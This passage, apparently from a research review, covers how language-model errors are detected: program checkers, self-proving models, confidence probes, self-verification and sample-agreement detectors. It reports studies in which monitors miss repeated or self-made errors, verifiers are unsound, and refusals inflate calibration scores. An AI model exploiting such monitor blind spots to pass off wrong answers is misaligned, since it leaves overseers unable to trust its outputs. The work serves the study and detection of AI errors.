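| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but ordinary accuracy fell each time, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. The check also missed many errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

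When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, however, the models picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so the accuracy gain there doesn't show that the original check had stopped losing right answers.

The experiment supports the claim that scoring models by ordinary accuracy discourages a useful check. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination is due to scoring. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

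The results also suggest that better incentives may not be enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The prompt stated the penalty, so the models either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to act on the rule.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects to the whole argument. It claims that a language model can only guess, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to generate something. A model does always produce text, but that text can be "I don't know", and GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions. A weaker and more plausible objection is that rewarding abstention doesn't by itself enable a model to recognise when it should abstain.

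### Errors that no program can avoid

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue for the title's claim without using calibration or one-off facts. They treat a language model as a program that returns an answer to every prompt, and the truth as a computable function that gives the correct answer. Any difference between the two answers is a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one unless it is the correct answer.

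The proof numbers the models 1, 2, 3 and so on, and numbers the prompts the same way. It then defines the correct answer to prompt *n* as one that none of the first *n* models gives. Model 5, for example, is wrong on prompt 5 and every later prompt. The correct answers are computable if a program can generate the list of models, because finding each one requires running only finitely many models. More training doesn't help, since the list can include a model at every stage of its training.

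But the proof defines the truth only after fixing the list of models. If that truth is computable, some program gets every answer right, but that program isn't on the list. The theorem doesn't show that the listed models must fail on arithmetic or on the actual facts about birthdays. It also gives no error rate, because users might never enter the prompts on which a model fails.

Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reply to this in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can fall below any chosen level, even if the model still errs on infinitely many prompts. For example, if prompts come from a fixed distribution, some finite set of them accounts for at least 99.9% of use. A model that has learned the right answers to that set errs at most 0.1% of the time, even if it gets all the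 others wrong.

That finite set may be far larger than any training set, so the reply doesn't guarantee a low error rate in practice. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the data grow. For facts in such data, a calibrated model's error rate would fall very slowly with more data. Xu and colleagues' theorem shows that some errors are unavoidable, though they may be vanishingly rare, while the one-off bound can imply frequent errors for a model that imitates its training text.

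Neither result determines whether a monitor can notice the errors. Kalai and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a model answers every question wrongly but states 0% confidence each time, so its stated confidence identifies every error.

The construction of Xu and colleagues can, however, be adapted to detection. For any model and any monitor that always reaches a verdict, one can define the truth so that the model's answer is wrong whenever the monitor approves it and right whenever the monitor flags it. The monitor is then mistaken about every answer, and the truth is still computable because a program can find it by running the model and the monitor. This is another worst-case result. It applies only to monitors that must work for every computable truth, so it doesn't apply to a monitor for multiplication.

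## Checking answers against known mathematical structure

A monitor for multiplication can succeed because 17 × 24 is always 408. It can catch some errors without redoing the multiplication. An old method, casting out nines, compares remainders after division by 9. The remainders of 17 and 24 are 8 and 6. Their product, 48, has remainder 3, so the correct answer must have remainder 3 too. The answer 398 has remainder 2 and is therefore wrong. But 480 has remainder 3 and passes, as does every other answer that is off by a multiple of 9. Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so the method never catches that mistake, even when repeated. A randomized test can avoid such blind spots.

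### A random test for matrix products

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of this kind for products of matrices, which are tables of numbers. The standard way to multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers. Multiplying one such matrix by a vector, a column of *n* numbers, takes only *n*². Suppose a program returns *C* as the product *AB*. The checker draws a vector *r* whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is correct, the two are always equal.

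For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. If *r* is (0, 1), then *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the test exposes the error. The vector (1, 1) also exposes it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) don't, because they multiply the column with the error by 0.

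A wrong *C* passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then *d* times *r*ⱼ, plus an amount that depends only on the other entries of *r*. Whatever that amount is, at most one of the two possible values of *r*ⱼ makes the total 0. The probability that a wrong *C* passes 20 independent rounds is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

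For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the standard product. With the same 60 million, the checker could recompute only 60,000 of the million entries of *C*, so it would find a single wrong entry 6% of the time. Freivalds' test also narrows down where an error is, since a mismatch in entry *i* means that row *i* of *C* contains an error.

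The guarantee holds for every *A*, *B* and *C*, because only the choice of *r* is random. But the program must not be able to predict *r*. If *r* were known in advance to be (1, 0), the program could fill the second column of *C* with any numbers and still pass the check.

### Checking a program with its own answers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, study such tests in general. A *program checker* checks a program's answer to one input. With high probability, it must accept if the program is right on every input, and reject if this answer is wrong. If this answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

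A checker may also ask the program further questions. Suppose a program is given two diagrams of dots joined by lines and claims that they are different, meaning that no renaming of the dots turns one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the diagrams, shuffles the names of its dots, and asks the program whether the result matches the first diagram. If the program is right on every input and the diagrams are different, its replies always agree with the coin. If the diagrams are the same apart from the names, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, so each reply has only a one-half chance of agreeing with the coin. The probability that a false claim passes 20 of these tests is less than one in a million. The checker only has to compare the replies with its coin tosses, so it needs no method of its own for comparing diagrams.

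Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld applied the same idea to a program's overall error rate. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises their results. A *self-tester* runs the program on random inputs and compares the answers with each other to determine whether the program is right on most inputs. A *self-corrector* then uses a program that is mostly right to find the right answer for any given input. Warmbrand notes that comparing the program with a second program is less safe, because both programmers may have made the same mistake. A self-tester must also run faster than any correct program for the task, not counting its calls to the program being tested, so it can't just compute the answers itself.

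Take a program that should compute remainders on division by 7, for whole numbers below seven million. Let sums of inputs wrap around at seven million, which doesn't affect their remainders, and let sums of remainders wrap around at 7. The correct function *f* then satisfies

*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*).

Functions with this property are *linear*. To find the remainder of 5,000,000 when divided by 7, a self-corrector splits it at random, for instance into 3,141,592 and 1,858,408. The program gives a remainder of 6 for each, and 6 + 6 equals 5 modulo 7, which is correct. The result is the same even if the program has a bug that affects only the input 5,000,000.

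Each part of a random split is equally likely to be any number in the range, so if the program errs on 1% of inputs, a split gives a wrong result at most 2% of the time. The most common result of five splits is wrong less than once in 10,000 times, whatever the question. The five results are independent because the self-corrector runs the program on different inputs each time. A vote among five copies of a classifier would be much less reliable, because all five could make the same mistake on the same photograph.

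### Programs that are consistent but wrong

The self-corrector depends on a low error rate, which the self-tester has to establish. The obvious test, called the *linearity test*, is to draw random *x* and *y* and check whether the program's answers satisfy the equation above. A correct program always passes, but so does one that always returns 0, and one that returns the remainder of 2*x* instead of that of *x*.

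A linear function on strings of *n* bits adds up a fixed selection of the bits, with 1 + 1 = 0, so there are 2*ⁿ* such functions. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states that if a program takes *n* bits, returns one bit and passes the linearity test with probability at least 1 − *ε*, then it agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of inputs, but we don't know which linear function.

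The proof is short if we accept two facts from Fourier analysis. For each linear function, let *c* be the share of inputs on which the program agrees with it, minus the share on which it disagrees. The first fact is that the squares of all these numbers add up to 1. The second is that their cubes add up to the probability of passing the test minus the probability of failing it. If *m* is the largest *c*, then

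sum of *c*³ ≤ *m* × (sum of *c*²) = *m*.

If the program fails a round with probability *ε*, the left-hand side is 1 − 2*ε*, so *m* is at least 1 − 2*ε*. The program therefore disagrees with the closest linear function on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. So a program that differs from every linear function on more than 1% of inputs has more than a 1% chance of failing each round, and less than a 1% chance of passing 500 rounds in a row.

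But suppose a program is meant to add up all 20 bits of its input and instead always returns the first bit. It passes every round, although half of its answers are wrong. More than a million linear functions would also pass, and, as in the two-world argument, the test results are the same whichever of them the program was meant to compute.

To find out whether the program computes the intended function, the tester needs some information about that function. For remainders, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld add a *neighbour test*, which checks that increasing the input by 1 increases the answer by 1. The program that returns the remainder of 2*x* always fails it. Both tests are needed, because a program that returns the remainder of *x* + 1 always passes the neighbour test but fails the linearity test. Only the correct function passes both every time, so linearity and the fact that 1 has remainder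 1 are enough to determine seven million answers.

Random tests can reliably pass programs that rarely err and fail those that often err, but they guarantee neither result for programs in between. Warmbrand describes a self-tester for multiplication with remainders that, with 99% confidence, passes programs that err on at most one input in 864 and fails those that err on at least one in 16. To reach this confidence, it needs about 6,900 rounds of the linearity test and 190 of the neighbour test.

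### Models trained to prove their answers

For most tasks, an answer is hard to check on its own but easier to check with a proof. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to supply one. It uses *interactive proofs*, in which a *verifier*, a fixed and fairly fast program, receives a question and an answer and may query the model, which acts as the *prover*, before accepting or rejecting the answer. The verifier must be *complete*, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a correct answer, and *sound*, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a wrong answer with a probability above a small number *s*.

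A model is *β-self-proving* if, on a random question from some fixed distribution, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct with probability at least *β*. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least *β* − *s*, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*.

Soundness holds for every question, whereas *β* is an average. In Rivest and Sloan's terms, a sound verifier makes the accepted answers reliable, and a high *β* makes the model useful. But *s* has to be small compared with the share of right answers. If *s* is 1% and a model proves 100 right answers but gives 9,900 wrong ones, the verifier may accept 99 of the wrong ones, so almost half of the answers it accepts would be wrong. Repeating the verification with new random questions from the verifier makes *s* smaller.

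Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 92 and 78 is 2, and the numbers −11 and 13 prove it, because

−11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2.

Any number that divides both 92 and 78 also divides the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 2. The verifier only has to check this equation and confirm that 2 divides both numbers. A wrong answer never passes, so *s* is 0.

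The researchers trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates examples of correct answers with valid proofs. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This method works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. A third method, *annotated* transcript learning, adds to the examples intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the proof.

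| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

These percentages imply that, per 1,000 answers from the model with plain transcript learning, the verifier accepts 603, all of them right, and rejects 397, about 12 of them wrong. It therefore catches every error, but nearly all the answers it rejects are right. With annotated examples, it rejects only 40 answers, about 14 of them wrong. The models trained on annotated examples also proved more answers than they could have by copying the algorithm for the number of steps shown in training. Verifier feedback was slow, with one run taking more than a month.

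The experiment shows that a model can learn to write proofs, but not yet that the proofs are useful, since Euclid's algorithm already computes greatest common divisors. Proofs would be more valuable for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning works under certain conditions. Let *C* be the largest number of tokens (the symbols a model writes) in the model's answer and proof, *B* a limit on the size of the model's parameters, and *L* a limit on how sharply its log-probabilities change with those parameters. Then

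4*C*²*B*²*L*² / *ε*²

examples are enough for a model that, on average over training runs, proves at least a share 1 − *ε* of its answers. Because *C* is squared, a proof system with proofs half as long needs only a quarter as many examples. The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters within the limit *B* reproduces the example proofs nearly all the time. It also assumes that the chance of reproducing them is a concave function of the parameters, which means that training can't get stuck on a false peak. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge. For verifier feedback, they show that each update moves the parameters, on average, in the direction that most increases the share of proven answers, but not that training reaches a good model.

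If training goes badly, the model proves fewer answers, but training doesn't affect the verifier's soundness. The guarantee for accepted answers therefore doesn't depend on the assumptions about learning.

In the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026), one of the paper's authors, presents reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of the paper's second method. Paradise also notes that the verifiers in such training have "rarely been provably sound". Unsound verifiers lead to the undetectable errors that Moya and colleagues describe.

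Other researchers replace the hand-written verifier with a trained one, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). This could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but it usually means giving up the proof of soundness. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model may reject valid arguments or miss flawed ones when a subject is near the limit of its competence. It therefore claims no formal guarantee, and measures how well such a verifier separates reliable answers from unreliable ones.

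### Where the test comes from

These tests check an answer without using a label for it. Freivalds' test uses the definition of a matrix product, the neighbour test uses a fact about remainders, and the verifier for common divisors uses a theorem. In each case, a person has written a *specification* of what makes an answer correct, and a program can use it in place of labels to check any number of new answers.

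Arithmetic and many other computational problems have complete specifications. Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes far too long in practice. This result guarantees only that an efficient verifier exists. The model still has to find answers that the verifier will accept, which may be infeasible.

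A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, but not that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. For example, it would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because there are no such primes.

Code can be tested this way only if someone has fully specified what it should do. Suppose a program should sort the list 3, 1, 2, 3, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. An empty list passes. If the specification also requires the output to contain every number in the input and no others, the program can still drop one of the 3s and return 1, 2, 3. The specification is complete only once it requires each number to appear as often as it did in the input.

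An incomplete specification is still useful, because an output that violates it is certainly wrong. But an output that satisfies it may also be wrong, and repeating the test doesn't help. Freivalds' test becomes more reliable with every round because each wrong matrix fails for at least half of the random vectors. But if the specification doesn't mention repetitions, no number of rounds will expose the missing 3.

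Most factual claims have only very incomplete specifications. A program can reject a birthday on 30 February, or a date of birth later than the date of death. But if a person was born on 12 May, the other 364 dates in an ordinary year usually satisfy such rules too. A checker needs a record of the birth to identify the correct date, and that record is external feedback.

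## Experiments on language models judging their own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022), tested whether models can estimate their own chances of being right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang and colleagues (2023), examined whether models can fix their own mistakes. According to Kumaran and colleagues' summary, models that reviewed their own reasoning failed to correct it and sometimes made it worse. The two results are compatible because a model can have a rough sense that an answer is risky without being able to produce a better one. Since then, many models have learned to write long chains of reasoning in which they check themselves unprompted, and researchers have learned to read signs of confidence from a model's internal values.

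All these experiments use an answer key to score the detector, but only some use one to build it. Asking a model to check its answer or comparing several of its answers requires no labels. A detector trained on answers marked right or wrong has received external feedback once, during training.

### What a probe of internal confidence predicts

When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to judge its own trivia answers, it rejected about a third of the wrong ones. They then looked for the source of these verdicts with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input. They trained the probe on the values at the line break directly after the answer, before the prompt asked for a verdict, to predict whether the model would call its answer correct.

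They repeated the test with Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, on 3,500 trivia questions. On the model's wrong answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.917. A prediction based on the model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.646.

The 0.917 figure measures how well the probe separates the errors that Qwen will reject from the errors that it will accept. Every answer in this comparison is wrong, so the figure does not measure how well the probe detects errors. The probe predicts Qwen's verdict, which is often mistaken. Out of 1,000 answers, Qwen gets about 585 right and 415 wrong. It rejects about 206 of the wrong answers and 29 of the right ones. A probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would flag the same 235 answers and miss the other 209 errors.

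This probe is trained to predict the model's own verdicts, so training it doesn't require an answer key. The researchers needed the key only to pick out the wrong answers for the comparison. For Gemma, they report that the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the model evaluates its answer a second time, partly independently of the process that chose it. In their tests, the model always picked the most probable next word, so its word probabilities could never favour a different answer. Gemma's stated confidence predicted its verdicts better than those probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.67. However, the two predicted whether the answer was right about equally well, at 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for word probabilities. A model can therefore use low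 word probabilities to find some of its errors without a second evaluation.

An intervention gives better evidence that Gemma uses the signal after the answer. The researchers scrambled Gemma's internal copy of the answer, which almost destroyed its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original values at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing the values there had no effect when the rest of the answer was intact, so the last word of the answer seems to carry the same information.

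A further, more useful probe predicted whether a model that changed a wrong answer would get it right on the second attempt. Training this probe does require an answer key. On trivia, its AUROC was 0.61 for Gemma and 0.68 for Qwen, compared with 0.48 and 0.58 for predictions from the models' behaviour. On a task in which Gemma had to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the probe's AUROC was 0.86. The internal values therefore contain some information about errors that the models' outputs don't show, though the advantage on trivia is modest.

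### When a second look helps

Even a verdict that misses many errors is useful if the answers it accepts are more reliable than the rest. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define the *verifier gain* as

share right among accepted answers − share right among all answers.

A verifier's gain is roughly how much accuracy a system could add by drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. The calculated gain is about 6 percentage points for Gemma's trivia verdicts and 14 for Qwen's. A verifier that accepts every answer has a gain of zero, even if the model is right 95% of the time and the verifier's judgments are therefore 95% accurate.

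Lu and colleagues tested 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, Sudoku, science and general knowledge. Without training the verifiers on labelled solutions, they prompted each one to reason about a solution and then call it correct or incorrect. The verifiers judged their own solutions, solutions from related models and solutions from other model families.

The gain from checking answers was smallest when models judged their own and largest when they judged those of other model families. Models that solved more problems didn't gain more from checking their own work, and they tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong solutions. Reasoning training raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points and made them better judges of other families' answers, but it reduced their gain from judging their own.

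Shared errors are one likely reason models miss their own mistakes. Across pairs of different models, a verifier accepted more of the solver's wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike. A verifier similar to the solver is probably prone to the same mistakes, and a model checking its own solutions is the most similar verifier possible.

Lu and colleagues also suggest that a second check may find little because the model, while solving the problem, has already corrected every error it can notice. The benefit of that first check would then already be included in the model's accuracy. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. These phrases don't prove that any checking took place, however. Later analyses cited by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify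 Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that most such checks have little effect on the final answer.

Gemma and Qwen had to answer the trivia questions without any reasoning, which left more errors for self-verification to find. This may explain why the trivia results look better than those of Lu and colleagues, who found little gain from self-verification on any task.

Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on questions of fact. Checking a completed Sudoku takes far less work than solving one, but a model usually needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to answer the question. Freivalds' test is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, contrary to their claim that none exists, though a model would have to know the test and apply it.

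A model can also review individual steps of its answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a method in which the model writes numbered steps one at a time, identifies the first wrong step and restarts from the step before it. This improved on ordinary reasoning by 20–40% across eight models and six benchmarks, but those gains relied on an answer key to identify the wrong solutions. The paper also reports a net improvement when the model had to detect its own errors, larger than that of earlier self-correction methods.

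### Training a model to check itself

Chen, Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. A program compared each answer with the key, and training rewarded the models directly for judging correctly whether their solutions were right. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't do well by approving everything. The method uses many correctness labels during training but none afterwards.

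For comparison, they trained the same models in the usual way, to solve problems. They then tested how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a DeepSeek model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions. Their results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but the largest model improved at judging almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. In these tests, the models judged someone else's work. A graph for the smallest model is more relevant to self-monitoring. It shows that the model judged its own solutions more accurately after learning to judge, with no corresponding rise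 after learning to solve.

Models trained only to judge answers also learned to solve problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7B model solved 38.4% of problems after learning only to judge, compared with 38.9% after learning to solve, and the judging-trained version's solutions were about a quarter as long. The two smaller models did slightly better after learning to judge than after learning to solve.

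The choice of training problems may limit what the models learn about their own errors. The researchers left out every problem that a model got wrong in all its attempts, because they regarded such problems as beyond its ability. A model that always fails on a problem badly needs to recognize that its answers are wrong, but this training gives it no practice on such problems. The training problems were also all mathematical, and a model that has learned to notice algebra mistakes may not have become any better at noticing factual errors such as wrong birthdays.

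### The same error in someone else's message

Whether a model corrects an error can depend on where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then lets the model continue. In one example, the model rejected a user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3 and gave the right answer, but when its own reply began with the same claim, it ended the reply without correcting it.

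Tsui's measure of the *self-correction blind spot* is

1 − (share corrected in the model's reply / share corrected in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning, tested on errors ranging from trivial slips to faulty steps in mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

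Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would lower it from 64.5% to about 7%. The share of correct final answers rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The added words required no training and didn't indicate what was wrong, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors but didn't start to do so on their own.

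Tsui traces the failure to training data. The typical training example for an ordinary chat model contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", whereas typical examples for reasoning models contain dozens. After Tsui trained a model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

The models may be treating the errors differently because of where they appear, rather than who made them. After an error in a user's message, the model starts a new reply, but an error in its own reply comes in the middle of that reply, where the most likely continuation may be to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position.

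A more serious limitation is that the experimenter planted the errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So the hidden ability is real, but it seems to cover only a small part of the errors models make on their own. Models may miss the rest because they lack the necessary knowledge.

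Tsui added "Wait" to answers that were known to be wrong. The word does not itself identify errors, so a user without an answer key would have to add it to every answer. The benefit would then depend on how many right answers the model changed to wrong ones.

Kumaran and colleagues found what looks like a similar bias when they gave Gemma wrong answers written by another model. On the same 1,929 questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, compared with 31% of the other model's plausible wrong answers and 2% of the other model's irrelevant answers. However, Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly, so it could usually produce a better answer than the other model's. It had failed to do so on every question where it judged its own error. The difference could therefore come from which questions Gemma can answer, without any preference for its own work.

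### Agreement among samples

Two well-known methods look for errors by asking a model the same question several times instead of asking it for a verdict. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, treats a statement as suspect if the model's other answers don't support it. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. Neither method needs labels, except to choose how much disagreement is enough to flag an answer.

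These methods miss errors that a model repeats. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They asked each question three times and counted a hallucination if none of the answers was right. They call the hallucination a *Ghost* if at least two of the three answers agree and *Flickering* if all three differ. In one Ghost, a model answered "baseball" three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto, a football player, plays. In one Flickering hallucination, it gave three different wrong answers when asked who composed *The Mission*.

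Disagreement among the answers distinguished Flickering hallucinations from correct answers well, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96. For Ghosts, the AUROCs were between 0.34 and 0.55, no better than chance.

The overall figure hides this difference. For the model LLaDA on trivia questions, 77.4% of hallucinations were Ghosts, with an AUROC of 0.506, and the rest were Flickering, with an AUROC of 0.963. The AUROC for all hallucinations is the weighted average,

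0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 ≈ 0.61.

The detector works very well on a quarter of the errors and not at all on the others, so its AUROC of 0.61 does not mean it is weakly useful for every error.

Darshan and colleagues point out that much of the contrast follows from the definitions, because they sort hallucinations by whether the answers agree and then test a detector that checks the same thing. They therefore kept the two groups but tried two other detectors, one that compares the wording of the full responses and one that compares their meaning. Flickering hallucinations were still easier to detect for every model and every set of questions, by 0.13 to 0.29 with wording and 0.08 to 0.26 with meaning. But these detectors also measure variation among the three responses, so this test is only partly independent of the definitions.

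A stricter test uses only one response at a time. LLaDA and one of the other models, Dream, are *diffusion* models, which fill in the words of an answer over many steps and not from left to right. Darshan and colleagues trained a detector on when the words became fixed and how confident the model was at that point. Unlike the comparison of samples, this detector needs labelled answers. It was again worse on Ghosts than on Flickering hallucinations. The difference was clear for LLaDA, but for Dream it was statistically significant on only one of three sets of questions. The detector's AUROC for Ghosts was 0.60 to 0.79, so repeated errors are still partly detectable. The model's average confidence during this process was much less useful. For LLaDA, it was about 95% for both right and wrong answers.

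Several samples from one model therefore can't replace several independent classifiers. The samples are drawn randomly and separately, but a false association in the model affects all of them. Their agreement can therefore make the model look far more accurate than it is, just as agreement among copies of a single classifier would.

Models differ a lot in how often they repeat their errors. Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the hallucinations for three of the models, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 questions. LLaDA alone repeated its error on 181 of these, compared with 17 for Dream alone. Whether an error repeats therefore often depends on the model rather than the question, which is a reason to compare answers from different models, as the results of Lu and colleagues also suggest. However, these results come from only three samples per question, and larger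 models may repeat their errors more or less often.

Sampling methods aren't trained on labelled data, so they can't overfit to the topic of a training set. They can still perform worse on a new topic if the model has more fixed false beliefs about it, and the samples don't reveal the decline.

### Probes on new topics

Hallucination probes are usually trained on labelled examples, and several studies test them on text unlike those examples. Their performance seems to drop little when a different model wrote the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on one model's internal values and text, then applied them to text by other models. AUROCs were typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also detects hallucinations without access to the internal values of the model that wrote the text,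 by having a second model read it.

Such probes therefore mostly detect something that any capable reader could find in the text, so they are weak evidence that a model has private knowledge of its own errors. This also makes the probes more practical, because a company can use an open model to inspect the output of a closed one.

Detectors are much more likely to fail when the task changes. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested simple probes and more elaborate detectors on Llama models, and found that both performed close to chance outside their training distribution, even when the training and test sets contained similar questions. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), detectors for Qwen3 models trained on two sets of questions did poorly on a third, with one clear exception. The paper attributes this to differences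 between the sets in the form of their answers and the kinds of error they contain.

A probe can fail when only the source of the answers changes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared pairs of examples. The average difference between true and hallucinated examples accounts for most of this signal. When the researchers used that difference to judge freely generated text, the AUROC fell to 0.477, slightly worse than chance. A high score on prepared examples is therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch a model's errors in use.

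Some probes hold up better on unfamiliar data. *ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how a model's internal values change from layer to layer. Its AUROC fell by an average of 8.6% on unfamiliar data sets but stayed at 0.66 or higher. The two older probes in the comparison lost only 10% to 12%. *Grounding Probes* kept AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on a second set of questions but did worse on dialogue and summaries.

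Kumaran and colleagues found that how well a probe transfers between two tasks can depend on which one it was trained on. A probe that predicts Gemma's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.93 on trivia after training on sentence comparison, but only 0.59 on sentence comparison after training on trivia. Probes that predict whether a changed answer would be right barely transferred in either direction.

A probe may also rank answers well on a new topic but flag far too many or too few of them. *Grounding Probes* notes that its standard threshold works less well on new data, and that users whose texts contain a different share of hallucinations must set their own. Setting it properly requires labelled examples from the new topic, which users of such a detector hoped to avoid needing.

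### Stated confidence in recent models

The simplest signal is the confidence a model states when asked. It requires no labels or access to internal values, and on some tests it has improved quickly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models 200 questions in each of three runs and scored their confidence with the *Brier score*, the average squared loss, where lower is better. The last column gives the score that a model with the same accuracy would get by always stating that accuracy as its confidence.

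| Answerer | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.18 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.24 |

Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored slightly better by stating 58% confidence for every answer, so its confidence was of little use. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly distinguished safer answers from riskier ones. The comparison with people means little because there was only one human tester. The scores also exclude questions that a model refused, so a model that declines the questions it finds hardest to assess may score better than one that attempts every question. GPT-5 Nano answered only 488 of 600.

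*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a similar improvement within weeks. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, some by almost 30 percentage points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

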